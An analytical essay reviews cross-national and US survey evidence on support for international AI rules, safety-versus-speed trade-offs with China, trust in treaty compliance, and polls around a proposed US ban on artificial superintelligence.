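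The gaps understate people's preferences a little, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same level and the choice could not depend on it. Where the levels differed, a gap of 2.9 points implies that people chose the international proposal about 53% of the time. The same calculation gives about 61% for safety. Respondents also chose whichever proposal came first 56% of the time, so the order on the screen influenced them more than the choice between national and international rules. (The order doesn't bias the results, because each version appeared equally often in both positions.)

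Making a proposal international also had little effect on its rating, raising the average by 0.06 points on the seven-point scale. Even the less popular versions of each feature averaged above the midpoint, so most of these publics would probably accept rules at either level.

According to the race-to-the-bottom argument, a country that adopts safety rules on its own may fall behind, so safety rules in particular should be international. If respondents had reasoned this way, making a proposal international should have raised support for safety proposals more than for innovation proposals, but it raised support for both about equally. A more general belief, perhaps that a worldwide technology needs worldwide rules, would fit the results better.

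Many respondents may also have been forming their opinions as they answered. Their preference for international rules grew from about two points in the first set of questions they saw to about five in the last, even though the topics came in random order.

### What each public preferred

The table gives the gaps in percentage points for each country. A minus sign means people preferred the alternative, and an asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level. The last column gives an estimate, from the same regression, of how often people would choose the kind of rule most like an AGI treaty, an international one made by governments for safety, over a random alternative.

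| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national | Treaty-like rule chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 14.2* | −3.0 | 7.0* | 59% |
| India | 3.0 | 1.6 | 5.4* | 55% |
| Brazil | 9.3* | −2.6* | 4.6* | 56% |
| Germany | 21.0* | 5.7* | 4.2* | 65% |
| United Kingdom | 22.2* | 5.2* | 3.4* | 65% |
| United States | 16.8* | 2.8* | 0.4 | 60% |
| China | 1.3 | 10.5* | −4.0* | 54% |

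The public in five of the seven countries preferred international rules. The Chinese public preferred national rules, and the American public had no clear preference. The 95% confidence interval for the American result runs from −0.9 to 1.7 points, so a strong preference either way is unlikely.

An average near zero could still hide two groups with opposite preferences. In Fathom's survey, Republicans were the only group to prefer national control of AGI to international coordination. The Pew Research Center found a similar divide in 2025, when 54% of Republicans but 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Lundgren and Tallberg found that left-right ideology made little difference, but they measured it with questions about income equality, public ownership and the welfare state, which are poor predictors of Americans' views on sovereignty.

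Public opinion in these two countries matters more than in the other five because most frontier AI comes from them. A British or Brazilian government that wanted a treaty could point to public support at home, but it would have far fewer developers to restrain. An American president would face little public pressure to choose international rules over national ones, and little resistance to doing so.

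The Chinese result is less discouraging than it looks. Chinese respondents cared much more about governments making the rules than about whether the rules were national or international, and governments would negotiate a treaty. By the same calculation as in the table, they would choose a safety rule made by governments 58% of the time if it were national and 54% if it were international. Public opinion also limits China's leaders less than it limits elected leaders.

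Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the dominant approaches to regulation don't match what citizens want, and suggest that governments seeking lasting public support may need to invest in international coordination. This is a fair conclusion for the five countries where the public preferred international rules. It doesn't follow for the United States, where the mismatch comes from the public's preference for safety and, to a smaller extent, for government authority. In China, more international rules would move policy away from what respondents preferred.

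Lundgren and Tallberg also write that people in all seven countries prefer safety to innovation, but the gaps in China and India are small and fall just short of statistical significance. Chinese respondents were nevertheless the strongest supporters of regulation in general, averaging 5.6 out of 7. They seem to want rules, but not necessarily rules that put safety ahead of innovation. Indian respondents averaged 4.8, the lowest of the seven countries and slightly below "somewhat agree".

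### Does being ahead in AI make people less keen on international rules?

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that Americans and Chinese are less willing to accept international governance because their countries lead in AI and have more to lose from common rules. Countries with few AI companies have more to gain from such rules. They compare this to people's views on trade and the environment, which also reflect how well their country competes.

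The order of the countries fits this quite well. South Africa, which has the strongest preference for international rules, and Brazil are the only two countries outside the top ten of the AI ranking that Lundgren and Tallberg use. The preference is weaker in Germany and Britain, and disappears or reverses in the United States and China. But there are only seven countries, and some of the differences between them are uncertain. For example, the gap between the British and American results is not quite statistically significant by itself.

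None of the study's eight preregistered hypotheses concerned differences between countries, so Lundgren and Tallberg offered this explanation after seeing the results. Besides leading in AI, the United States and China are both very large military powers that are used to setting their own rules, and their citizens might resist international rules on many subjects. Researchers could separate the two explanations with an experiment asking the same people about AI and about a technology in which neither country leads.

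The explanation also seems to require that people know, or at least sense, that their country is ahead. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race*, a survey from June 2026, only 12% of Americans thought the United States was ahead of China in AI, while 36% thought China was ahead and 33% were not sure. Most Americans are therefore unlikely to be motivated by protecting a lead. They might be reluctant to accept common rules because they fear falling further behind, but that is a different motive, and politicians would have to respond to it differently.

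The results for warfare give the theory mixed support. Under the theory, a leading power should protect its advantage most in warfare. Chinese respondents did strongly prefer national rules for military AI, but Americans had no significant preference even there. Competitive position may partly explain the Chinese result, but something else, such as a general attachment to sovereignty, could explain the American result just as well.

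### Stronger support for rules on military AI

Across all seven countries, the preference for international rules was much stronger for warfare than for the other two uses of AI:

| Use of AI | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 12.1* | 0.6 | 2.2* |
| Policing | 11.8* | 4.6* | 1.6* |
| Warfare | 13.7* | 3.4* | 5.0* |

This makes sense because a country can largely decide for itself how its employers and police use AI, but what it can safely do with its weapons depends on what other countries do with theirs. AGI resembles warfare in this respect, since an accident or a rival's breakthrough could affect everyone. The warfare result is therefore probably the best guide to how people would think about AGI.

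The wording may also have contributed. Before each topic, respondents read a short introduction to its benefits and risks. The one on warfare mentioned arms races and the international laws of war, while the other two mentioned problems such as lost jobs, bias and violations of privacy. Reading about arms races gave people an obvious reason to think internationally. A campaign for an AGI treaty would mention arms races too, but its opponents would reply that the other side might cheat, an argument the respondents didn't hear.

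Before the experiment, respondents said whether their country should work with others on global problems "even if this reduces" its sovereignty. Those who agreed clearly preferred international AI rules, which is unsurprising because the two questions cover nearly the same thing. The more interesting finding is that those who disagreed were, on average, roughly neutral about international rules rather than opposed to them. Perhaps they didn't see such rules as a loss of sovereignty, in which case an opposing campaign could change their minds.

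Confidence in the United Nations made only a modest difference. Supporters of a treaty therefore don't have to persuade people to trust the UN first, although respondents might have reacted differently if the proposals had named the UN as the regulator.

People with a high income, a university-level education and a professional or managerial job were no more internationalist about AI than people with none of these. But they were 8.5 points less inclined to put safety before innovation. Officials and executives mostly come from this group, so a government that consulted only people like them would underestimate how much the public cares about safety.

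### What the experiment left out

Respondents judged rules for automated call centres, facial recognition and attack drones, most of which already exist, rather than rules for AGI. Those who saw AI as riskier and less predictable preferred safety more strongly, and fears of losing control might strengthen that preference. But perceived risk had less effect on whether people wanted national or international rules, so alarm about AGI would not necessarily create demand for a treaty.

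The international proposals also left out anything unpleasant, such as inspectors, costs or a rival that might refuse to join. Lundgren and Tallberg kept the proposals simple so that people could compare them easily, which makes the estimates clear. But it also means that "international" could refer to a treaty with penalties, a set of technical standards or a vague declaration. Half of the international proposals had technology firms as their authors, which would make them industry agreements rather than treaties.

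Respondents had to choose between national and international rules, but a real treaty would need both because governments carry out international commitments largely through their own laws. Respondents also couldn't reject both proposals, the usual limitation of a conjoint experiment.

The samples came from online panels, with quotas for age, sex and education. People with little schooling were scarce, especially in India, South Africa and Britain, where the researchers weighted some respondents to count as many as 16 or 17 times. Uncertainty about the level of regulation is therefore more than twice as large in those three countries as in the United States, despite similar sample sizes. The unweighted results were similar.

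About 39% of respondents failed an attention check, with failure rates of 53% in India and 44% in the United States. The check was easy to miss because it came at the end of a paragraph about news sources. Respondents who passed had slightly stronger preferences than the full sample, so careless answers probably made the preferences look weaker than they are.

The Chinese answers are harder to interpret, because some respondents may have picked national rules and government authority as the safest answers. In experiments published in 2024, the political scientist Erin Baggott Carter and colleagues found that Chinese citizens expressed much less support for their government when they could answer indirectly. A conjoint experiment reduces this problem because someone who chooses an international proposal might have liked its purpose or its author, so no single choice reveals their view of international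 rules. China's government also officially favours international cooperation on AI, so international rules may not have seemed a disloyal choice.

### The same question without a trade-off

Surveys that let people support several kinds of regulation at once produce much larger majorities. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. About 70% thought AI regulation was necessary, and a clear majority wanted international laws.

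Respondents could endorse more than one approach, and majorities also supported regulation by their own government and joint regulation by government and industry. The study covers far more countries than the experiment and shows little resistance to the idea of international AI law in most of them. But where this study found a large majority for international rules, Lundgren and Tallberg found a gap of three points when they made people choose between national and international rules.

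### Whom people trust to regulate AI

The Pew Research Center instead asked people which of the major powers they trusted to regulate AI, as part of a survey of more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026. Lippert (2026) and three colleagues at Pew present the results in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*. In Australia, South Korea and the United States, around seven in ten adults or more expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades. If people think of job losses when they hear about AI, their concern may add little support for a treaty, because Lundgren and Tallberg found only a slight preference for international rules in the workplace.

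Headlines about the trust question made it sound more global than it was. *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, puts the number of countries and regions compared at 12, not 37. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) reports the medians for the seven middle-income countries where Pew asked the question. Those medians appear below beside results from a year earlier, taken from Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025).

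| Median share who trust each power to regulate AI | 25 countries, 2025 | 7 middle-income countries, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 27% | 43% |
| United States | 37% | 35% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% |

The two columns cover different sets of countries, so they don't show that trust in China rose by 16 points in a year or that trust in the EU collapsed. Nine of the 25 countries in the first survey were EU members. China came first in 2026 in countries such as Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. Some of the change may still be real. Moira Fagan, a Pew researcher, said that opinions of China had improved in many middle-income countries over the past year, which probably raised trust in its regulation of AI.

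Distrust of the major powers could lead people to prefer either an international body or their own government. *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (Axios, 2025) reports that in Pew's 2025 survey, 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI, slightly more than trusted the EU. Pew didn't offer an international body as an option, so its results can't show which people would choose. In a typical country among the seven, though, fewer than half of people trust the US to regulate AI, and the same is true of China and the EU. This suggests that an inspectorate that seemed to answer to any one of them would start without the trust of most of the public.

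## Does fear of falling behind China weaken support? Polls and experiments, 2018 to 2026

Respondents in the seven-country experiment never read that a rival might overtake them, but opponents of an AGI treaty would keep raising this. In June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT appeared, Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 US adults online through the polling company YouGov. Part of the survey, reported in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), tested whether messages about an arms race with China changed what people wanted.

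### The 2018 arms-race experiment

Everyone read that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were spending billions on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations and propaganda. About a quarter of respondents read nothing else. The others each read one of three further messages:

- The nationalist message was that some military and technology leaders wanted the government to invest much more to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo in which a senior National Security Council official compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project.
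- The war-risk message was that both countries might rush to deploy military AI they could not fully understand or control, and that this could lead to catastrophic accidents. It quoted Elon Musk's warning that competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war.
- The common-humanity message contained the same warning about accidents, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who feared AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation and also thought researchers could use it for the good of the world.

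Respondents then gave their views on two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. The full results are in *Appendix B* of the survey report:

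| Message | Invest more: agree | Invest more: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| War risk | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

The rest were neutral or didn't know. The only clear effect Zhang and Dafoe found was that the war-risk message reduced support for military investment. Their chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports a 27% fall, but the share who agreed fell by only three percentage points. The average answer fell from about 0.6 to 0.4 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), so the 27% is probably a relative fall in a score like this.

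The nationalist message, the one most like a campaign against a treaty, had no clear effect. Support for cooperation was three points lower among people who read it, which could easily be chance, and support for military investment was no higher. This is mildly reassuring for supporters of a treaty. But with about 500 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a real effect of five or six points. The comparison group had also just read about an arms race with China, so some of the fear may already have influenced everyone's answers.

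Many people didn't see investment and cooperation as alternatives. Their views on one barely predicted their views on the other (the correlation was −0.05, according to *Appendix C*). The correlation was slightly stronger, at −0.12, among people who had read the war-risk message.

Zhang and Dafoe also asked how likely it was that the two countries could cooperate on each of five problems. On average, respondents put the chance of cooperation on making AI safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values at 48%, the highest of the five, though only 28% of respondents put it at 60% or more. Preventing AI surveillance from violating privacy and civil liberties came last, at 40%. The published answers imply averages of about 45% for preventing cyberattacks and 43% for banning autonomous weapons.

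### Choosing between safety and speed

In more recent polls, people have to choose. In June 2024, the AI Policy Institute, an American non-profit that advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development, gave 1,040 people two such choices, as TIME reported. By July, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, had published a survey in which it asked about limits on AI before and after raising the threat of Chinese leadership. Gallup's question comes from its 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, reported by Vigers and Lall.

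*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters. Change Research polled 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, and Swartz describes that poll in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Politico has published two relevant polls. *Poll* (Politico, 2026) gives the results for Trump voters in the first, and *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises the second.

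| Poll | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | A careful approach that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, or moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose the careful approach |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | Using the US lead to stop any country building powerful AI, or building it as fast as possible to outpace China | 50% to 23% for stopping it |
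| America's New Majority Project, by July 2024 | Limits on AI development in the US, or development as quickly as possible, after considering the threat of Chinese leadership | 50% to 33% for limits |
| Gallup, spring 2025 | Keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or developing it as quickly as possible even with fewer such rules | 80% to 9% for keeping the rules |
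| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development to manage risks to the US, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% for care |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules even if the lead may go to China, or avoiding that risk | A majority for stricter rules |
| Politico, May 2026 (Trump voters) | Safe, well-regulated AI even if China develops faster, or speed to beat China even with fewer safeguards | MAGA voters tied at 42%; 54% of other Trump voters chose safety |
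| Politico, September 2026 | Whether it is acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the risk of AI destroying humanity | Split |

### What caution costs in each question

Gallup's question presented slower development as the downside of caution, but didn't ask respondents to imagine another country winning. Support was also easier to give because the question asked about maintaining rules rather than adding new ones, and because the rules covered data security, which is popular for reasons unrelated to AGI. The 80% is therefore not evidence of support for slowing down enough to lose the lead.

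In Gallup's survey, 79% of respondents said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% must have wanted both the lead and the rules. We can't tell from the survey which they would give up first.

Fox News named China in its question, and respondents still favored caution by about four to one. But they could choose careful development without reading that China would then get ahead. They may have assumed that the United States would keep its lead, or not thought about it. Naming China alone therefore doesn't seem to reduce support much. Support is weaker when people read that the United States could lose its lead by being cautious, as in the Change Research and Politico questions.

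The AI Policy Institute's two questions made the cautious option easier to choose. In one, the careful approach meant keeping dangerous tools from America's enemies, which gave respondents who feared China a reason to choose it. In the other, the cautious option was for the United States to use its advantage to prevent *any* country from building powerful AI. That would also remove the danger from China, though through American power rather than an agreement. Even so, only 50% chose it, and about a quarter chose neither option.

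America's New Majority Project came closest to measuring the effect of fear directly. At first, 66% of its respondents preferred policies that limit rapid AI development in the United States, and 19% policies that allow it. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader, 50% still wanted limits and 33% wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible, shrinking the lead for limits from 47 points to 17.

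This probably overstates the effect of one mention of China. Between the two questions, people had to consider whether leadership by the Chinese Communist Party was a greater danger than rapid development at home, and some may have guessed which way the pollster wanted them to move. The second question also reworded the fast option so that "Americans" would do the developing. But a real campaign would repeat the message for months. The result is still the best evidence that fear of China can greatly reduce support for limits without eliminating its lead.

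Change Research asked about "ceding" a lead, which assumes that the United States has one. Two months later, the Pew Research Center found that few Americans thought it did. People who think the lead is already lost may not mind risking it. A poll that asked about falling further behind might get a different answer.

### How people can fear extinction and still want to keep up

In Politico's September poll, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents as a whole split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. These answers seem inconsistent at first, since a country gains nothing from winning a race that kills everyone.

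One explanation is that "a real possibility" covers a wide range of probabilities. Someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both have agreed, and the person at 1% might consider Chinese dominance the more pressing danger. Others may have agreed without much thought.

But people who take the danger very seriously could also object to slowing down alone. They may expect China to build the same system a few months later, so that an American delay would give up the lead without removing the danger. This is the last step of the race-to-the-bottom argument, and it is a reason to want an agreement with China. Politico's question doesn't distinguish these people from those who simply want to win.

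Most trade-off polls on AI have the same limitation. They measure whether Americans would accept limits on themselves while China does not slow down, but a treaty is meant to slow China down too. Someone who chose speed in these polls might still support a treaty, so a politician who cites them as evidence against one is misreading them. How many of these people would support a treaty depends on whether they trust China to comply.

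### Party, age and attachment to the lead

Americans are less divided by party on AI than on most issues. The political scientist Matt Levendusky, quoted by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in 2026, called the lack of polarisation "particularly striking". In Gallup's trade-off question, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans chose to keep the rules.

The parties look further apart on competition with China. In the Pew survey of June 2026, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. In Politico's September poll, Trump voters were especially likely to make the lead a priority. But Swartz reports that in March 2025 a majority in every party preferred stricter rules, even if these made American companies less competitive globally. When Change Research named China in its question a year later, more Republicans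 still chose regulation than opposed it, though they may not have been a majority if some had no opinion.

The difference among Trump voters may have less to do with China than it appears. In Politico's May poll, supporters of his Make America Great Again (MAGA) movement were 12 points less likely than his other voters to put safety first. But *Americans Say AI Benefits Are Not Worth the Risks* (El Baz and Bach, 2026) reports a similar gap on a question that didn't mention China. In July 2026, 40% of MAGA Republicans and 54% of other Republicans said there was too little regulation of advanced technologies like AI. Loyalty to a president who has opposed regulation could explain both gaps. If so, many of these voters might accept a treaty that Trump negotiated.

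Only 13% of Trump voters told Politico that the federal government should stay out and leave AI to the market. Dean Ball, who led the writing of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, concluded from the results that Americans want moderate outcomes and "don't actually want to shut the whole thing down". Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute and wants more caution than the administration does, had concluded much the same from his own poll two years earlier. An agreement to slow AI down may therefore be easier to defend to voters than one to stop it.

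Views also differ by age. Pew found that 56% of people aged 65 or over considered American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. In the survey by America's New Majority Project, 43% of all respondents but 23% of Generation Z agreed that Chinese leadership in AI was a greater risk to safety than rapid development in the United States. Older Americans vote at higher rates, so fear of China may count for more in an election than in a survey of all adults.

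Pew's figures also suggest that many people care only mildly about the lead. Another 34% called it only somewhat important, and 22% called it not too important or not important at all. In RAND's earlier survey, only 37% rated the importance of American leadership a 10 out of 10, compared with 48% for overseeing the most capable systems.

### Who paid for the poll

A sponsor can influence a poll's result without making up data, because it decides what people choose between. The AI Policy Institute wanted to show support for caution and offered an attractive version of it. America's New Majority Project, which divides voters into a "New Majority" and a "Left Minority", asked about the "Chinese Communist Party", a name that probably makes Americans more suspicious than "China" does.

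The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of actors, musicians, writers and others whose work AI threatens, paid for another poll. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports that more respondents supported AI guardrails and copyright protection than said it was important for America to lead China in technology. The campaign has an interest in that result. Respondents also rated these statements separately, so they didn't have to choose between guardrails and leading China.

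Sponsors' interests can't explain most of the support for caution, however. Gallup's partner exists to promote American competitiveness and is unlikely to have wanted an 80% to 9% result in favour of rules that might slow AI down. A Democratic and a Republican polling firm jointly ran the Fox News poll, which produced a similar majority. The differences between the polls seem to depend more on how much respondents were asked to give up for caution.

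### Would China keep an agreement?

In the survey by America's New Majority Project, 74% of Americans didn't trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with potential international agreements to limit AI development, including 82% of Republicans, 75% of swing voters and 66% of Democrats. Only 4% of respondents had a great deal of trust.

The survey is more than two years old, and attitudes towards China have softened since. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) reports that more than half of Americans now support cooperation and engagement with China, including a growing number of Republicans. But in a Brookings Institution survey published on 5 December 2026, Democrats favoured cooperation while Republicans wanted the United States to maintain its advantage (EconoTimes, *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds*).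 People can want to engage with a country without trusting it, so the 74% may not have fallen much.

People often want deals with countries they distrust. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, American Compass, a conservative think tank, asked Americans whether he should seek a deal to increase economic cooperation or take a hard line that would further separate the two economies. They preferred a deal by 66% to 12%. So did "China Hawks", by 55% to 24%. These were the 39% of Americans who saw China as a rival or adversary and opposed both Chinese investment and chip exports to China. But trade brings benefits straight away, and a country can stop trading if the other side cheats, whereas under an AI treaty it might discover a secret project too late to catch up.

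Something similar may be true of autonomous weapons. In 2018, Americans put the chance of cooperation with China on a ban below 50%, yet large majorities in the later Maryland surveys favoured a treaty. The surveys had different respondents, so they can't show that anyone held both views, though the two are consistent.

Suppose a voter thinks China has a 30% chance of keeping an AI treaty. She values a treaty that both sides keep at +4, compared with no treaty. If China cheats and nobody notices, the result is −4, because the United States has slowed down and China hasn't. If inspectors catch the cheating early, the United States can resume development and loses only a little, so the result is −1. The treaty's average value to her is then:

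- without inspections: 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 4 = −1.6
- with inspections that always catch cheating: 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = +0.5

She would oppose the treaty without inspections and support it with them, though she distrusts China equally in both cases. For the treaty to be worth having, inspectors would need to catch cheating a little over three times in four. The required rate would be lower if the risk of getting caught made China more likely to comply, and higher if she thought even a short delay could be disastrous.

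Someone might also support an agreement they expect China to break because it would give other countries a reason to act together against the violator, or because a temporary slowdown seems better than none. Or they might only like the idea of a treaty in general, and abandon it as soon as an opponent mentioned cheating. When a poll finds both support and distrust in the same population, we can't tell from it which of these reasons people have.

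Wording about verification could therefore greatly affect support. In 1982, *The New York Times* and CBS News asked Americans about a freeze on American and Soviet nuclear weapons. A large majority supported it, but most opposed it if either side could cheat without detection. Weak enforcement and verification was also the most damaging objection in the experiment by Herzog and colleagues on the nuclear ban treaty.

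Neither result carries over directly to AI. Americans knew that satellites could photograph missile silos, but few know how an inspector would check what a data centre is doing. A promise of verification raises support only if people believe it, and people who distrust China may also distrust an agency that says China is complying.

None of the AI polls above varied how well compliance with an agreement could be verified, and none asked directly about an agreement with China on superintelligence. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 1,000 registered voters by the communications firm Bryson Gillette, in which 58% opposed companies building superintelligence and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. These voters might welcome an agreement that stopped Chinese companies too, but they might also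 expect China to ignore it.

The closest wording is still Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 statement, which included common safety standards and the possibility that the United States might have to give up some of its advantages. Respondents who were shown no other message agreed with it by about three to one, though more than a third were neutral or didn't know. A pollster could update it by offering half the respondents an agreement that relied on China's word, and the other half the same agreement with inspections and a right to resume development if China cheated. If support was much higher in the second group, a government that wanted a treaty would have a political as well as a security reason to settle the inspections before announcing the limits.

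## Bans, standards and votes: US polls around the Sanders–Casar bill

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders (I-Vermont) and Representative Greg Casar (D-Texas) introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced models. Under the bill, the United States would limit its own AI before seeking agreements with other countries. In a poll published two weeks earlier, 68% of likely voters supported the proposal. In a June survey, however, only 21% chose a ban when the alternative was mandatory safety standards.

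### What the bill would do

The ban covers both AI that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks and AI that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The first definition sets a low bar, because a system that beats people at most tasks is close to what many researchers call AGI. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also included systems that only *match* human performance across a broad range of tasks. Voters who imagine a machine far beyond any human may therefore be supporting a ban on something less advanced.

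The pause would start immediately and apply to systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold for a "frontier" model. By mid-2025, developers had trained more than 30 models on that scale, according to the research group Epoch AI. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves them.

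The bill's sponsors rely on part of the race-to-the-bottom argument. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) lists promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if they could not proceed safely, and says the companies are racing ahead without proper precautions. A law that bound every American developer would relieve the competitive pressure among them but not from developers abroad.

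The bill's international part is an instruction to negotiate. According to the sponsors' summary, the bill would make it US policy to pursue international agreements, coordinate with allies and use measures such as export controls to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence anywhere. The summary describes no inspectorate, and the American pause would not depend on what other countries did. Presidents have tended to treat instructions from Congress to negotiate as advice, because the Constitution puts them in charge of diplomacy.

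If the department took 18 months to hire its staff and write its rules, the pause would last longer than American models' usual lead over Chinese ones, which Amodei estimates at 6–12 months. Sanders accepts that the plan ultimately needs China's cooperation. In an interview with Cappelletti (2026), *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, he compared the task to the nuclear treaty that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev.

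### The poll that found 68% in favour

Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters whether they supported or opposed temporarily pausing advanced AI development and permanently prohibiting superintelligent programs, according to a paraphrase of the question by the progressive news site Common Dreams. The proposal was supported by 68% and opposed by 25%. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans, a small gap for a proposal from two prominent progressives in Congress.

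The poll came out on 9 September, before the sponsors had introduced the bill, so the 68% were responding to the idea rather than to the bill's charters, prison terms or computing threshold. The question also combined two measures, so people who wanted only a pause on today's models or only a permanent ban had to give a single answer to both.

Respondents to a support-or-oppose question also have to imagine the alternative. Many probably compared the proposal with current policy, under which the federal government places few limits on AI developers. They might have answered differently if the pollster had also offered another proposal for changing that policy.

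### How the alternative changes the majority

In June, the AI Policy Institute offered different alternatives in an online survey of 1,007 likely voters (margin of error about four points). *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) describes three forced choices between policies. Under "no regulation", users of AI would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. Under "regulatory guardrails", developers would have to meet safety and security standards for their most advanced models. Under the "ban", building anything more powerful than existing AI would be illegal until research had proved it safe.

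The full results are in AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026):

| Choice | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 82% to 7% | 77% to 9% | 74% to 8% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 73% to 11% | 56% to 24% | 60% to 17% |
| Standards or ban | 66% to 21% | 64% to 26% | 69% to 18% | 66% to 19% |

Both questions described the ban almost identically, but support for it fell from 63% when the alternative was no regulation to 21% when the alternative was standards. At least 42% of voters must have chosen the ban in one question but not in the other. Similarly, 57% would have kept new data centres out of their community when the alternative was data centres without AI rules, but this fell to 38% when the alternative included rules.

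The AI Policy Institute concludes that most people who support a ban do so because they don't want AI left unregulated. This seems right for the ban it described, and it probably explains much of the 68% in the Data for Progress poll as well. That figure is close to the 63% who preferred a ban to no regulation, as one would expect if people compared the bill with doing nothing.

But the survey doesn't show that voters would reject the Sanders–Casar bill in favour of standards. The ban in the institute's question resembles the bill's temporary pause, and respondents had no option to ban superintelligence permanently while allowing other AI under strict rules. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. At least 48% must have both agreed with this and preferred standards to the ban. Their answers would be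 consistent if they wanted to stop superhuman AI without stopping every improvement on today's models.

The standards option was also very attractive. It required developers to prevent AI from evading human control, which implied that they already knew how. People who believe such guardrails would work have little reason to want a ban, but the usual case for a ban is that nobody can yet make them work for superintelligence. A fairer test would tell half the respondents that experts disagree about whether the guardrails would work.

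Adding a middle option has a similar effect. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave people four choices for what American AI companies should do. 47% wanted them to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published twelve days earlier, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Quinnipiac's figures can be cited accurately to show either that 77% want AI companies to slow down or stop, or that only 30% want them to stop.

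The results above come from questions about American rules or American companies. The AI Policy Institute also asked whether the United States should work with other countries on shared safety standards for the most advanced AI, and 55% said yes, 26% said no and 19% were unsure. A bill requiring safety tests before release had more support, with 71% in favor and 13% opposed. Respondents read an argument for and against each proposal. Supporters of international standards argued that common rules would stop companies from moving to countries with weaker ones, which would be a race to the bottom between governments. Opponents argued that foreign governments would gain influence over American companies while China carried on without restrictions.

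Support for shared standards was weakest among Republicans, at 49% to 33%. A chart of Republican opinion in the institute's report is headed "every oversight measure tested clears 65%" but omits this question. The institute, whose sister organisation lobbies for AI safety policy, still published the figure elsewhere in the report. The result is one of the more useful ones for judging support for a treaty, because respondents had just read the objection opponents would be most likely to make.

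### Widespread alarm about different dangers

In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. Most adults (86%) supported independent safety standards for developers, even if the standards slowed AI down. Only 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies.

However, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, compared with 33% who were more worried about autonomous AI agents. A treaty limiting superintelligence would mainly address the less common worry, although it might also keep the most dangerous tools away from criminals. Other concerns have little to do with either. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, which Cappelletti reported in September, 53% were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41%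 a year earlier. A government could address that concern with rules on electricity and water, without negotiating with other countries.

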